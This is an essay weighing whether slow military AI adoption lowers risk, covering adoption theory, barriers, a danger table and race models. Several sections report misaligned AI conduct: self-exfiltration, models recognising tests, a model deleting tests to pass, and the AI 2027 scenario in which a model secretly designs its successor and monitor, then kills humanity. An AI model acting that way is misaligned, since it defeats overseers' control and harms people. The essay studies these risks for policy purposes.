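# Does slow military adoption of AI reduce risk if the main dangers arise in frontier development?

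## How AI reaches an armed force, and what slows it

Military adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) means that armed forces use AI in real work, with the training, doctrine and organization this requires. Buying a system is only one part of adoption, which usually takes years. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These frontier developers, or laboratories, work much faster.

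Opinions differ on what the gap between the two speeds means. The White House treats it as a weakness, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on the United States to "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to keep its military lead. A commentary in the defence journal War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon's "slow and steady" approach is not a flaw, even if it may come mostly from bureaucratic inertia, because past bets on apparently transformative technologies often proved costly, destabilizing and hard to undo. Whether slow adoption also protects people from dangerous AI depends on the stage of an AI system's life at which the danger arises.

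### From the laboratory to the unit

An AI company trains a model on very large amounts of data and tests what it can do and how it misbehaves. Before release, the company often uses the model itself, which is called internal deployment. Its engineers might, for example, use the model to write the code for its successor. An armed force typically gets involved after the company releases the model to customers. It signs a contract, tests the model or the product around it, connects it to military networks and data, and trains people to use it. In the last stage, commanders rely on the system, planning operations on the assumption that it will work.

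When people call armed forces slow to adopt AI, they mean the delay between a model's release and the military's reliance on it. That delay does not by itself make the laboratory test the model for longer or wait longer to use it internally.

Some steps in military adoption are fast. The Pentagon's internal platform for generative AI opened 54 days after the launch order, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Within about six months, the platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 percent of the total defence population. Those numbers measure access, not how many units have changed the way they plan or fight. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, treats acquiring AI and building the ability to use it responsibly as separate challenges.

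AI also reaches armed forces by several routes. *AI on the Frontline*, a memo from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes sanctioned programmes, experiments during exercises, updates in the theatre of war, and bottom-up "shadow" use. An officer pasting planning notes into an unapproved commercial chatbot would be an example of shadow use. Procurement rules delay sanctioned programmes far more than they delay this kind of use.

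The most common example of military AI today is the decision-support system, software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a human who decides. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses Palantir's Maven Smart System as an example. Maven has been in development since 2017 and has relied mainly on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that recognizes objects in images. Palantir's platform recently incorporated Claude, Anthropic's frontier model. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision had raised the pace of targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. These figures come from a user of the system and measure speed, not accuracy. In the war with Iran, according to CNAS (2026), AI tools synthesized intelligence,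 helped to prioritize targets and built strike packages, the combinations of forces for a particular attack.

Maven shows how AI can reach an armed force faster. A laboratory's newest general-purpose model can be added to a product that soldiers already know, so much of the slow work of adoption is already done.

Two further terms concern the laboratories that develop AI. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a model asked to make a faulty program pass its tests might delete the tests, which leaves the program faulty. Racing pressure is the incentive to cut safety work because a rival may finish first. A company that planned three months of testing has a reason to stop after four weeks if it learns that a competitor will release a model next month. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race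 and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the contest to build AI of very broad ability, presents the choice between speed and caution as one of the central dilemmas. Its contributors also debate whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before anyone has built such a system.

### Money, organization and diffusion

The standard account of why some armed forces adopt technology faster than others is adoption-capacity theory. It comes from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who directs Perry World House and served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that to take up a new way of fighting, an armed force needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organizational capacity to change recruiting, training and operations. *Artificial Intelligence, International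 Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) describes what affects these requirements. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and whether commercial demand drives the technology. The organizational capacity required depends on whether the innovation disrupts what the force regards as its central task or threatens the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots.

The aircraft carrier is his main illustration. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and saw the carrier as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies, which had less invested in the battleship, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. Britain had the ship and the money, but its navy had no internal reason to demote the battleship.

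The theory predicts that armed forces will adopt some kinds of AI faster than others. Horowitz described Project Maven, the programme behind today's system, as comparatively easy to adopt because software that sorts drone footage threatens nobody's career. By contrast, the US military failed to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers autonomously, a decision he attributed to bureaucratic resistance to a disruptive technology. On this reasoning, delay should be shortest for software that fits into existing staff work, which is also the form in which a frontier model most easily reaches an armed force.

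Horowitz built the theory for major changes in the way forces fight, and said in 2018 that it needed adapting for AI. He was then writing about narrow systems, each good at one task. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, have also objected to one of his tests, which used the age of terrorist groups to measure their flexibility. They thought size was a better measure. Their objection concerns how to measure organizational capacity, and does not undermine the simpler claim that reorganization is difficult and that successful organizations resist it.

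In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, used economic history to argue that great powers gain less from inventing a technology than from spreading it through the whole economy. Although the United States did not build the world's most sophisticated machinery in the decades before 1914, by 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. It achieved this by using machine tools in almost every industry and training large numbers of ordinary engineers to run them.

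That essay is about economic power, but Ding and Dafoe (2021) had already made a similar case about military power in *Engines of Power*. They treat AI, like electricity, as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only when other things change around it. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one electric motor gained little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, so electricity had its full effect on manufacturing productivity only in the 1920s, although industrial dynamos had appeared in the 1870s. Ding and Dafoe do not count owning a dynamo as diffusion. Armed forces followed a similar course. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but a weak electrical industry at home kept it from exploiting electricity as fully as Britain did.

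Ding and Dafoe expect AI to favor armed forces that can draw on a strong domestic AI industry, whereas Horowitz thought commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between forces. Ding and Dafoe also argue that the civilian economy drives the development of general-purpose technologies. If they are right, AI will keep changing while an armed force waits to adopt it.

Ding's argument explains why the benefits of a technology arrive late, after thousands of organizations have reorganized to use it, but harm can come sooner. A badly designed targeting tool can do damage in the first unit that trusts it, and a misaligned model could do damage in the company that trained it, even if no one else ever adopts it.

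### Eight barriers

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who is now at the research organization GovAI, offers the most detailed recent inventory of what holds the US military back. He worked from his own service, from interviews and from the case of autonomous drones, and he notes drily that the Army needed twelve years to replace a fitness test. His eight barriers overlap:

1. Technical problems: engineers must still solve research problems, such as running a capable vision model on a small drone with little power.
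2. Cultural inertia: individuals and teams resist change, and senior officers cling to the platforms on which they built their careers.
3. Bureaucratic processes: rules on requirements, contracts and purchasing stand between a working product and an order.
4. Political obstacles: legislators, companies, campaigners or voters oppose a new system or defend the old one that it would replace.
5. Industrial challenges: factories, components, workers or funding fall short of what mass production needs.
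6. Testing and evaluation requirements: officials must check safety, performance and reliability in successive rounds before wide use.
7. Integration complexities: units must fit the system into their organization and training, and learn to trust it.
8. Oversight constraints: human beings must approve missions and the use of force, which caps the speed of any system under them.

Steckler counts autonomous drones among the hardest challenges in military AI. Software for analysis or planning needs no assembly line, costs less to test and, if it is not lethal, faces lighter oversight. But it needs data centres and secure computing, and it raises the same problem of trust. A defence official told him that a US warship captain postponed an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces because of uncertainty about using the system in combat.

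Some of the barriers, such as testing and human approval, exist to catch faults, while others, such as cultural inertia and a shortage of batteries, have no safety purpose. Steckler would break down many of the barriers but keep and modernize testing, evaluation and oversight. A separate article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that the Pentagon was right to remove rules that blocked adoption but now has to show that it can evaluate AI before deploying it.

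Some barriers can also fall quickly. Steckler expects that if a total war with a country such as China began tomorrow, political resistance would disappear first and bureaucratic delay would shrink with it, but component shortages and integration work would remain.

### When delay lowers risk

Slow adoption makes people safer only if three conditions hold together.

Slow military adoption reduces a risk only if the harm requires a military user. If a targeting tool mistakes a school for a barracks, nobody dies until a unit acts on its list, so the risk is absent as long as no unit has the tool. But if a model disables the monitoring on its developer's own servers, the harm occurs before any officer has seen a contract.

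Slow adoption helps only if the time gained is used to fix or test something. Horowitz has argued, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that the relationship between AI and nuclear stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience. In an interview, Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he said that responsible use is hardest early on, when expertise is low. One danger he describes is automation bias, which he defines as trusting an algorithm more than its known accuracy warrants, such as treating a system that is right 80 percent of the time as if it were right 95 percent of the time. In a study with Lauren Kahn, he found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more came closer to the right level of trust.

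People move along that curve through training and supervised experience, not by waiting. The US Army spent about a decade trying to pair Apache helicopters with the ageing Shadow drone but learned little from the effort. Steckler, whose squadron took part, recalls that junior leaders had no good channel for reporting that the idea was failing. Frontier models add another difficulty because they change so fast. A force that spends two years testing one may produce a thorough report on a model its supplier has already replaced.

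Delay reduces overall risk only if it does not raise another risk by more. Horowitz suggests asking what did the job before and how well. An exhausted officer watching a radar screen for missile launches also makes mistakes, and withholding a better system lets those mistakes continue. Steckler writes that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan asked urgently for mine-resistant vehicles, and that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of multi-year delays. Haste has also killed troops, as when the military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam and left marines with a weapon prone to failure. Delay can lead to haste, because a force that postpones adoption in peacetime may have to rush it once war starts. The United States put the B-29 bomber into production in the Second World War before testing was complete, and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

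## Which AI dangers need an armed force to do harm

Slow military adoption of AI can make people safer from a danger only if an armed force's use of AI contributes to the harm. Some dangers clearly meet this condition, others clearly do not, and a few begin in a laboratory but grow worse once armed forces adopt the model. The table sorts eight dangers by this condition. "Delay" here means that armed forces adopt AI more slowly while laboratories develop it at the same pace.

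| Danger | Where it arises | Does harm need a military user? | What delay does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield accidents | In units that rely on the system | Yes | Lowers the risk, lastingly only if the force uses the time to test and train |
| Inadvertent escalation | Between states in a crisis | Usually; a cyberattack from outside any armed force could also set it off | Lowers the risk, and more so if both sides wait |
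| AI in nuclear command | In warning, analysis and communication systems | Yes | Lowers the risk of error in a state's own systems, but not in its rival's |
| Seizure of power with automated forces | Among the people who control the models and the forces | Yes | Preserves the ability of human soldiers to refuse orders |
| Misaligned models acting from inside a laboratory | In training and internal deployment | No, but weapons would add to the harm | Leaves the origin untouched; may limit how far the harm goes |
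| Theft of models | On the developer's servers | No | Changes little; leaves fewer copies for thieves to reach |
| Criminal or terrorist misuse | Among people with access to released or stolen models | No | Does not slow attackers; may leave military networks with weaker defences |
| Racing pressure | Between companies and between states | No | Uncertain: may reduce demand, or increase the fear of falling behind |

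### Accidents, escalation and nuclear command

Battlefield accidents are the clearest reason to delay adoption, because they can happen only once a unit has the system and relies on it. Armed forces have had similar failures with ordinary software, such as when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and they responded with decades of investment in testing. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, explains why the old methods work less well on neural networks, the technology behind frontier models. Engineers write the rules of conventional software and can trace them, but they train a neural network on data, and nobody can predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation by reading its trillions of numerical parameters. Delaying adoption keeps this unpredictability out of a force's weapons for as long as the delay lasts.

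A fault in a decision-support system can begin far from the military unit it harms. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that enemy tampering, corrupt or outdated data, and misalignment can directly affect decisions about the use of force. It adds that commercial frontier models inside these systems may not have been tested enough for security and reliability. Delaying adoption keeps these faults out of military decisions but does not fix the model.

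Inadvertent escalation usually needs at least one armed force that acts on automated advice. Suppose one side's software misclassifies an exercise as preparation for an attack and recommends moving missile launchers out of their bases. The other side's software detects the movement and recommends an alert. If staff officers on either side still do this work, the process is slower and the two sides have more time to clear up the mistake by telephone.

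Cyber operations leave less time to intervene. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expected cyberwarfare to see the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI, because logistics do not hold it back and it already moves at machine speed. He wants "circuit breakers" like those that automatically halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. Cyberspace is also where a crisis could most easily begin even if no armed force had adopted AI. For example, if a company's misbehaving model broke into a foreign power grid, the government there might think another state was responsible.

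Nuclear command needs a military user almost by definition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points to an American plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. The plan relies on AI to take in and analyse information so that commanders can decide faster, and one of its priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. AI could therefore influence a nuclear decision without any authority to launch, by shaping what the people with that authority see. A small reduction in the chance of a false alarm matters a great deal here, so the argument for adopting AI slowly is strong.

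A state that keeps AI out of its own nuclear command can still be endangered by a rival's military AI. Its missile submarines deter attack because they can survive a first strike and retaliate. If a rival built autonomous drones that could find and follow those submarines, the state would have a reason to launch early in a crisis.

### Dangers that need no soldier

A laboratory that uses its own model internally may give it access to source code, servers and the training of later models. Withers, Kim and Chiu single out two abilities that could make misalignment hard or impossible to reverse, and neither requires military approval. One is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there, where its operators cannot correct it or shut it down. The model would need hacking skill and a way out of its network. The other is AI research itself. Models already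 generate training data, write training code and help to evaluate their successors, so a misaligned model could pass its tendencies on to the next version or overlook that version's faults.

This danger is no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, CNAS (2026) called the incident a clear example of misalignment.

Theft of a model can also happen and do harm without an armed force. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine that China steals the leading American model early in 2027. For an earlier point in the story, they estimate that a stolen model could speed up Chinese AI research by nearly 50 percent. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, judged in 2025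 that no American AI project was on track to be secure against theft by a foreign state by 2027. Military adoption gives thieves more targets by putting copies of a model on government networks. Delaying adoption removes those targets, but thieves can still go after the original on the company's servers.

Criminals and terrorists can use AI to cause harm without reorganizing or retraining an armed force. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, relies on other obstacles. A biological attack still requires materials, specialized equipment and practical skill that a chatbot cannot simply provide, and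 governments can act at those points, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products. In cybersecurity, they argue, AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Armed forces defend networks too, so a force that adopts AI slowly could lose that benefit while attackers keep theirs.

Companies already race each other without a military motive. Withers, Kim and Chiu describe developers competing for market share, with hundreds of billions of dollars of company value depending on being visibly ahead, which makes it hard to justify moving scarce researchers and computing power to alignment. Slower military buying could remove one customer from this contest, but it could also lead a government that feels exposed to press its laboratories to go faster.

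### When armed forces become the means

A misaligned model that begins in a laboratory could do more harm with weapons, and *AI 2027* gives one of the most detailed accounts of how it might get them. *AI 2027* says that much of its scenario is guesswork. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but not that they are likely.

In the ending where the race continues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a misaligned model, Agent-4, that secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own aims. OpenBrain then runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5, which also designs much of the system that monitors it. By December 2027, cabinet officials and military leaders regularly consult Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it could plausibly attempt a coup at that point, but that people could probably still "pull the plug". Humans keep the lead in physical capabilities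 and control the nuclear weapons, so Agent-5 mostly follows the rules and waits.

In the scenario, the armed forces become involved in 2028, when Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using its own models to build terrifying weapons and promises to match them within months. The commanders set aside their discomfort about removing humans from decisions, while China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones without the usual red tape, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a sham peace, under which a single successor loyal to both AIs replaces them. In mid-2030 this successor releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

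In this story, the model at first holds back because humans command the armed forces. Later, fear of a foreign armed force is the justification for building the factories that make people dispensable. The model kills people with pathogens and uses drones at the end.

Slow adoption would help in such a world by keeping weapons under human command for longer. In the scenario, that delay disappears within months because each government believes it is about to lose a war. Superhuman engineering also removes the component shortages that Steckler expects to persist even in a total war. A reader who doubts that factories could be producing a million robots a month within a year should expect military friction to offer more protection than it does in the scenario.

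Human plotters could use armed forces in a similar way. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, argues that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers must carry out orders and officials must keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems took over their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

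Davidson and colleagues described several ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a laboratory could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later systems that armed forces eventually deploy. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking.

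Delay protects against ways of seizing power that depend on automated troops, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. It would protect more if the force used the time to settle whose orders its machines should obey and to search them for hidden loyalties. Exclusive access to a powerful model is different, because the group that holds it can gain influence before any robot carries a weapon. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of company leaders and government officials gains control over the future through a superhuman AI aligned with its wishes, largely because the AI gives it such good advice.

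A sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe without an armed force. It could break into a company or copy itself abroad entirely through computer networks. Biological weapons would require a person or machine to obtain and handle materials. The AI might hire or deceive people to do this, but every purchase and laboratory procedure would give someone a chance to notice. Whether people still command an armed force could decide whether they can recover control after a catastrophe.

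### Misalignment in military hands

According to *Off Target*, a CNAS working paper from March 2026, commanders have so far kept frontier models away from important decisions mainly because the models were not good enough. Withers, Kim and Chiu argue that as the models improve, trust will become the limit on military use.

The paper distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Making a targeting system more capable reduces its mistakes if the only problem is that it recognizes vehicles poorly, but if training has taught it to select the wrong targets, it will find more of them. Tests can miss misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. The agent's behaviour looked perfect in training, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. A model that can recognize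 a test is even harder to judge. According to the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be under test more than 80 percent of the time on some evaluations, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor.

Withers and colleagues suggest several reasons why misalignment may be more likely in war. Enemies deceive and disrupt, so a model faces situations unlike those in its training. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work may require a model to withhold information, mislead an opponent or support the lawful use of force. The model would have to learn when such behaviour is authorized and avoid it otherwise. Stories about military AI turning on its operators may also affect models that train on them, though this is the most speculative of the reasons. Withers and colleagues acknowledge that there has been little research on whether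 military settings change a model's tendency to misbehave.

Current restrictions contain some of the danger. Agencies limit the data that an analytical model can read, deny planning systems the authority to execute decisions, and run cyber tools in closed environments. But each restriction also makes the systems less useful. A better analytical model would gain more from additional data, and a better cyber model would gain more from access to the open internet. The paper therefore predicts pressure to loosen the limits just as the models become more capable of doing harm.

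A related proposal, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk (2026)*, holds that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from the risk that human personnel pose. Existing insider-risk programmes have not adapted to this. The paper proposes applying established measures for staff, such as continuous evaluation and monitoring, to AI models in high-stakes work.

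None of this is a recommendation to go slowly. Withers and colleagues call the urgency of American policy appropriate, and want agencies to run exercises in which testers assume that the model is working against its operators. They also advise buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. A force that postponed adoption without building these skills would meet the same problem later, perhaps in a more capable model. The newer model might also behave better, since Withers and colleagues note that some later releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable and showed less misaligned behaviour.

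### Whether slow diffusion works as a brake

Narayanan and Kapoor make an influential general case that slow diffusion limits the harm from AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They restated it in September 2025 in a newsletter of the same name, writing that risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Before a new ability affects society, companies must turn models into products, users must learn to work with them, and organizations and laws must change. People can intervene at each stage.

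Narayanan and Kapoor address one fear about misalignment by arguing that organizations grant AI systems responsibility in steps, and that a system must behave well at each one. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of something important. They regard a model that only pretends to behave well as a serious but manageable engineering problem, because developers can examine its internals and other defences surround it.

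They also expect regulation to restrain races between companies. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators made them bear the cost. They observe that Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did best among self-driving car companies, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. They argue similarly that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station harms the country that built it.

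They exclude military AI from this analysis because it involves secret capabilities and dynamics of its own. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, addresses it in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*. He argues that war weakens the pressures that make civilian institutions careful.

He puts incentives first. A doctor who relies on an unproven tool risks a lawsuit, while an officer who declines one may fear that the enemy has it. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy reinforces that fear. It states that "speed wins", treats slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and calls for a review of resources for exercises that do not use AI meaningfully.

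Other people also bear the consequences of the mistakes. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and it could afford for some to fail at the taxpayer's expense. Civilians can be harmed even when the software works. Sullivan reports that AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The law of war's limit on expected civilian harm applies to each strike separately, so a longer list of lawful targets can raise total civilian deaths without any single strike breaking the rule.

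Secrecy makes military errors hard to find. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal case, and a rejected job applicant can sue over a biased hiring program, but after an air strike, investigators may never learn who was in the building. Classification keeps the data from independent researchers, and legal doctrines such as the state secrets privilege can keep lawsuits out of court. Military researchers found that misidentification was behind about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, when people made most of the identifications.

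Sullivan is more convincing about feedback than about speed. He describes armed forces as sprinting to adopt AI, but much of his American evidence consists of orders, contracts and access, and the barriers Steckler lists must still be overcome before these lead to reliance. The use of Claude in operations against Iran, less than 24 hours after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a national security risk, does show how deeply a model can become part of military work.

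Slow adoption of AI protects hospital patients because each cautious step reveals errors and someone is held accountable for ignoring them. An armed force can adopt AI just as slowly but learn much less. For example, it may take five years to field a system and another five to discover that it is failing.

Another gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a developer has already deployed a new model when it gives the model access to the company's own servers. No other organization has to adopt the model before it can do harm, and the developer can complete every step from product to user in days. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. Laboratories can contain their own models if that is right, but otherwise slow adoption by the rest of society, including armed forces, would not prevent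 the harm.

### Delay on one side and on both

People who fear the race to build advanced AI and people who fear losing it disagree about how much slow military adoption helps. The AI Futures Project expects an international race to lead developers to cut corners on safety. In its scenario, China is only a few months behind, so the United States continues development despite signs that its model is misaligned. On this view, slowing military adoption while the laboratories continue targets the wrong stage.

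The American government argues instead for aggressive adoption, on the grounds that a country that hesitates gives its rivals the lead. Scharre gives a reason to take this argument seriously, though he rejects the idea of an arms race in spending. He says that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget and that the real competition is over whose organizational culture can adopt the technology successfully. If so, a force that adopts AI slowly falls behind in the part of the contest that matters most.

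The effect of waiting depends heavily on whether one side waits or both do. If only one of two rival countries delays putting AI into its air defences, it avoids accidents with its own system, whatever the rival does, but remains exposed to the rival's errors. If the rival's system works well, the country that waited may also fall behind. Its generals will then press to catch up, possibly with less testing than they would have demanded at the start. If the rival's early system fails often, the country that waited has lost little and can study the failures.

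If both governments wait, neither falls behind the other. Both avoid the accidents, decisions in a crisis stay closer to human speed, and each has less reason to rush later. Researchers use formal models of technology races to try to work out exactly when such restraint can hold. The practical difficulty is that each government has to believe the other is really waiting.

Arms control has solved problems of this kind with physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz recall that during the Cold War the Soviet Union had a banned missile, the SS-20, that looked from the outside like a permitted one, the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable instrument can establish in advance what an AI system will do. Private companies rather than governments lead AI development, and the technology can change during negotiations. Fujimoto and Benz therefore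 also discuss confidence-building measures, by which states reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreeing on limits.

Another obstacle is that the side that is behind has more to gain from a pause. In *AI 2027*, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause when his country is three months behind, but the American president agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that there is no reason to stop while they are winning.

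Even if both armed forces kept to an agreement to delay adopting AI, companies in both countries could still train new models and use them internally. Fujimoto and Benz describe another proposal that is aimed at AI development. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that resembles nuclear deterrence, states would respond to a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage of its AI projects. That sabotage could start a war between armed forces that had adopted very little AI.

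## What race models imply about delay in the armed forces

Slow military adoption could make AI developers race less hard, though they race each other even without a military customer. A company or government has less reason to cut safety work if it thinks a rival who finishes first could not soon turn the lead into military force. Formal models of technology races help show how much that belief matters.

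### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a simple model, since extended by other researchers, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, c, equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

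Suppose μ is 1. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.6 scores 0.2. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.4. The probability that the winner's AI works equals its safety level, 0.1. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone, so the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

Each team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

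In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then alike, so the task is to find a safety level that no team would want to change if all the others had chosen it too. With n teams at the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose that one team lowers its safety by a very small amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, because that is the chance that its strongest rival was ahead by less than ε.
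- Each extra victory is worth s × e to the team. Its own win has an expected value of s, while the rival's win would have given it s(1 − e). The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, or se/μ = 1/n. This gives

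s = μ/(ne),

the same result that Armstrong and colleagues published. If the formula gives more than 1, no team gains by cutting safety and s stays at 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, the risk is about 44 percent. At 0.5, it is zero, because neither team has a reason to take any risk.

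### Where military delay enters

The model does not include calendar time, so it cannot represent a delay in the armed forces as extra time for safety research. Such a delay can matter in the model only by lowering e.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write that enmity may be high either because states are already bitter rivals or because the technology would give the winner a large gain in power. They expect little corner-cutting in a race to build the next fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because the loser would be only slightly worse off.

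Slow adoption could make a race to build advanced AI a little more like a race to build a fighter jet, because the losing side would have time to catch up. If Chinese planners believe that American forces would need ten years to make use of a breakthrough, an American victory in the race threatens them less. The delay would not reassure them, however, if they expected the new AI to eliminate it, as happens in *AI 2027*.

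The benefit of lowering enmity also depends heavily on its starting level. With two teams, lowering it from 1 to 0.9 reduces the risk by less than 6 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the risk by about 17. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 still leaves a 60 percent risk, and the risk disappears only when enmity falls to 0.2.

A state's enmity, meaning how much it would lose if its rival won, depends on what the rival could do after winning. Slow American adoption therefore lowers China's enmity. The United States would still lose as much as before if China won, and perhaps more if its forces lacked defences that use AI.

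Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their method can be extended to unequal stakes. Suppose that slow American adoption reduces China's enmity to 0.5, while America's stays at 1 because Chinese forces adopt quickly. With μ = 1 and neither side knowing its own or the other's capability, the more careful side wins with probability (1 − d)²/2, where d is the gap between the two safety levels. The equilibrium safety levels are about 0.78 for China and 0.68 for the United States, and the risk of disaster is about 28 percent, compared with 50 percent if both have an enmity of 1. China takes more care because it has less to fear from losing, which lets the United States take more care too. The United States still takes less care than China, so it wins about 60 percent of the time.

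In this calculation, delay by one armed force makes the race safer, and the delaying country's developers win more often than their rivals. The calculation assumes that the American government does not respond to the delay by pushing its laboratories harder, and the size of the benefit depends on invented numbers.

### What the teams know about each other

The risk falls to zero at an enmity of 0.5 only if the teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this state, because people knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's frontier developers can compare their models on public tests, so they know much more.

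Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. In the first case, weak teams cut safety to make up for their weakness. In the second, the leader's safety depends on its lead, because it can afford precautions only if the next team is far behind. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

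| Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but much less when the teams know something about capabilities. Halving enmity lowers the risk by only 11 points if each team knows its own capability, so the race would remain dangerous even if the military stakes fell sharply.

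Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to this model through a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, a state with a small lead wins only slightly more often than its rival, so cutting corners gains it little. When decisiveness is very high, the result is the same as in the original model. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

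Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. Their spending rose to 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944, and they went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

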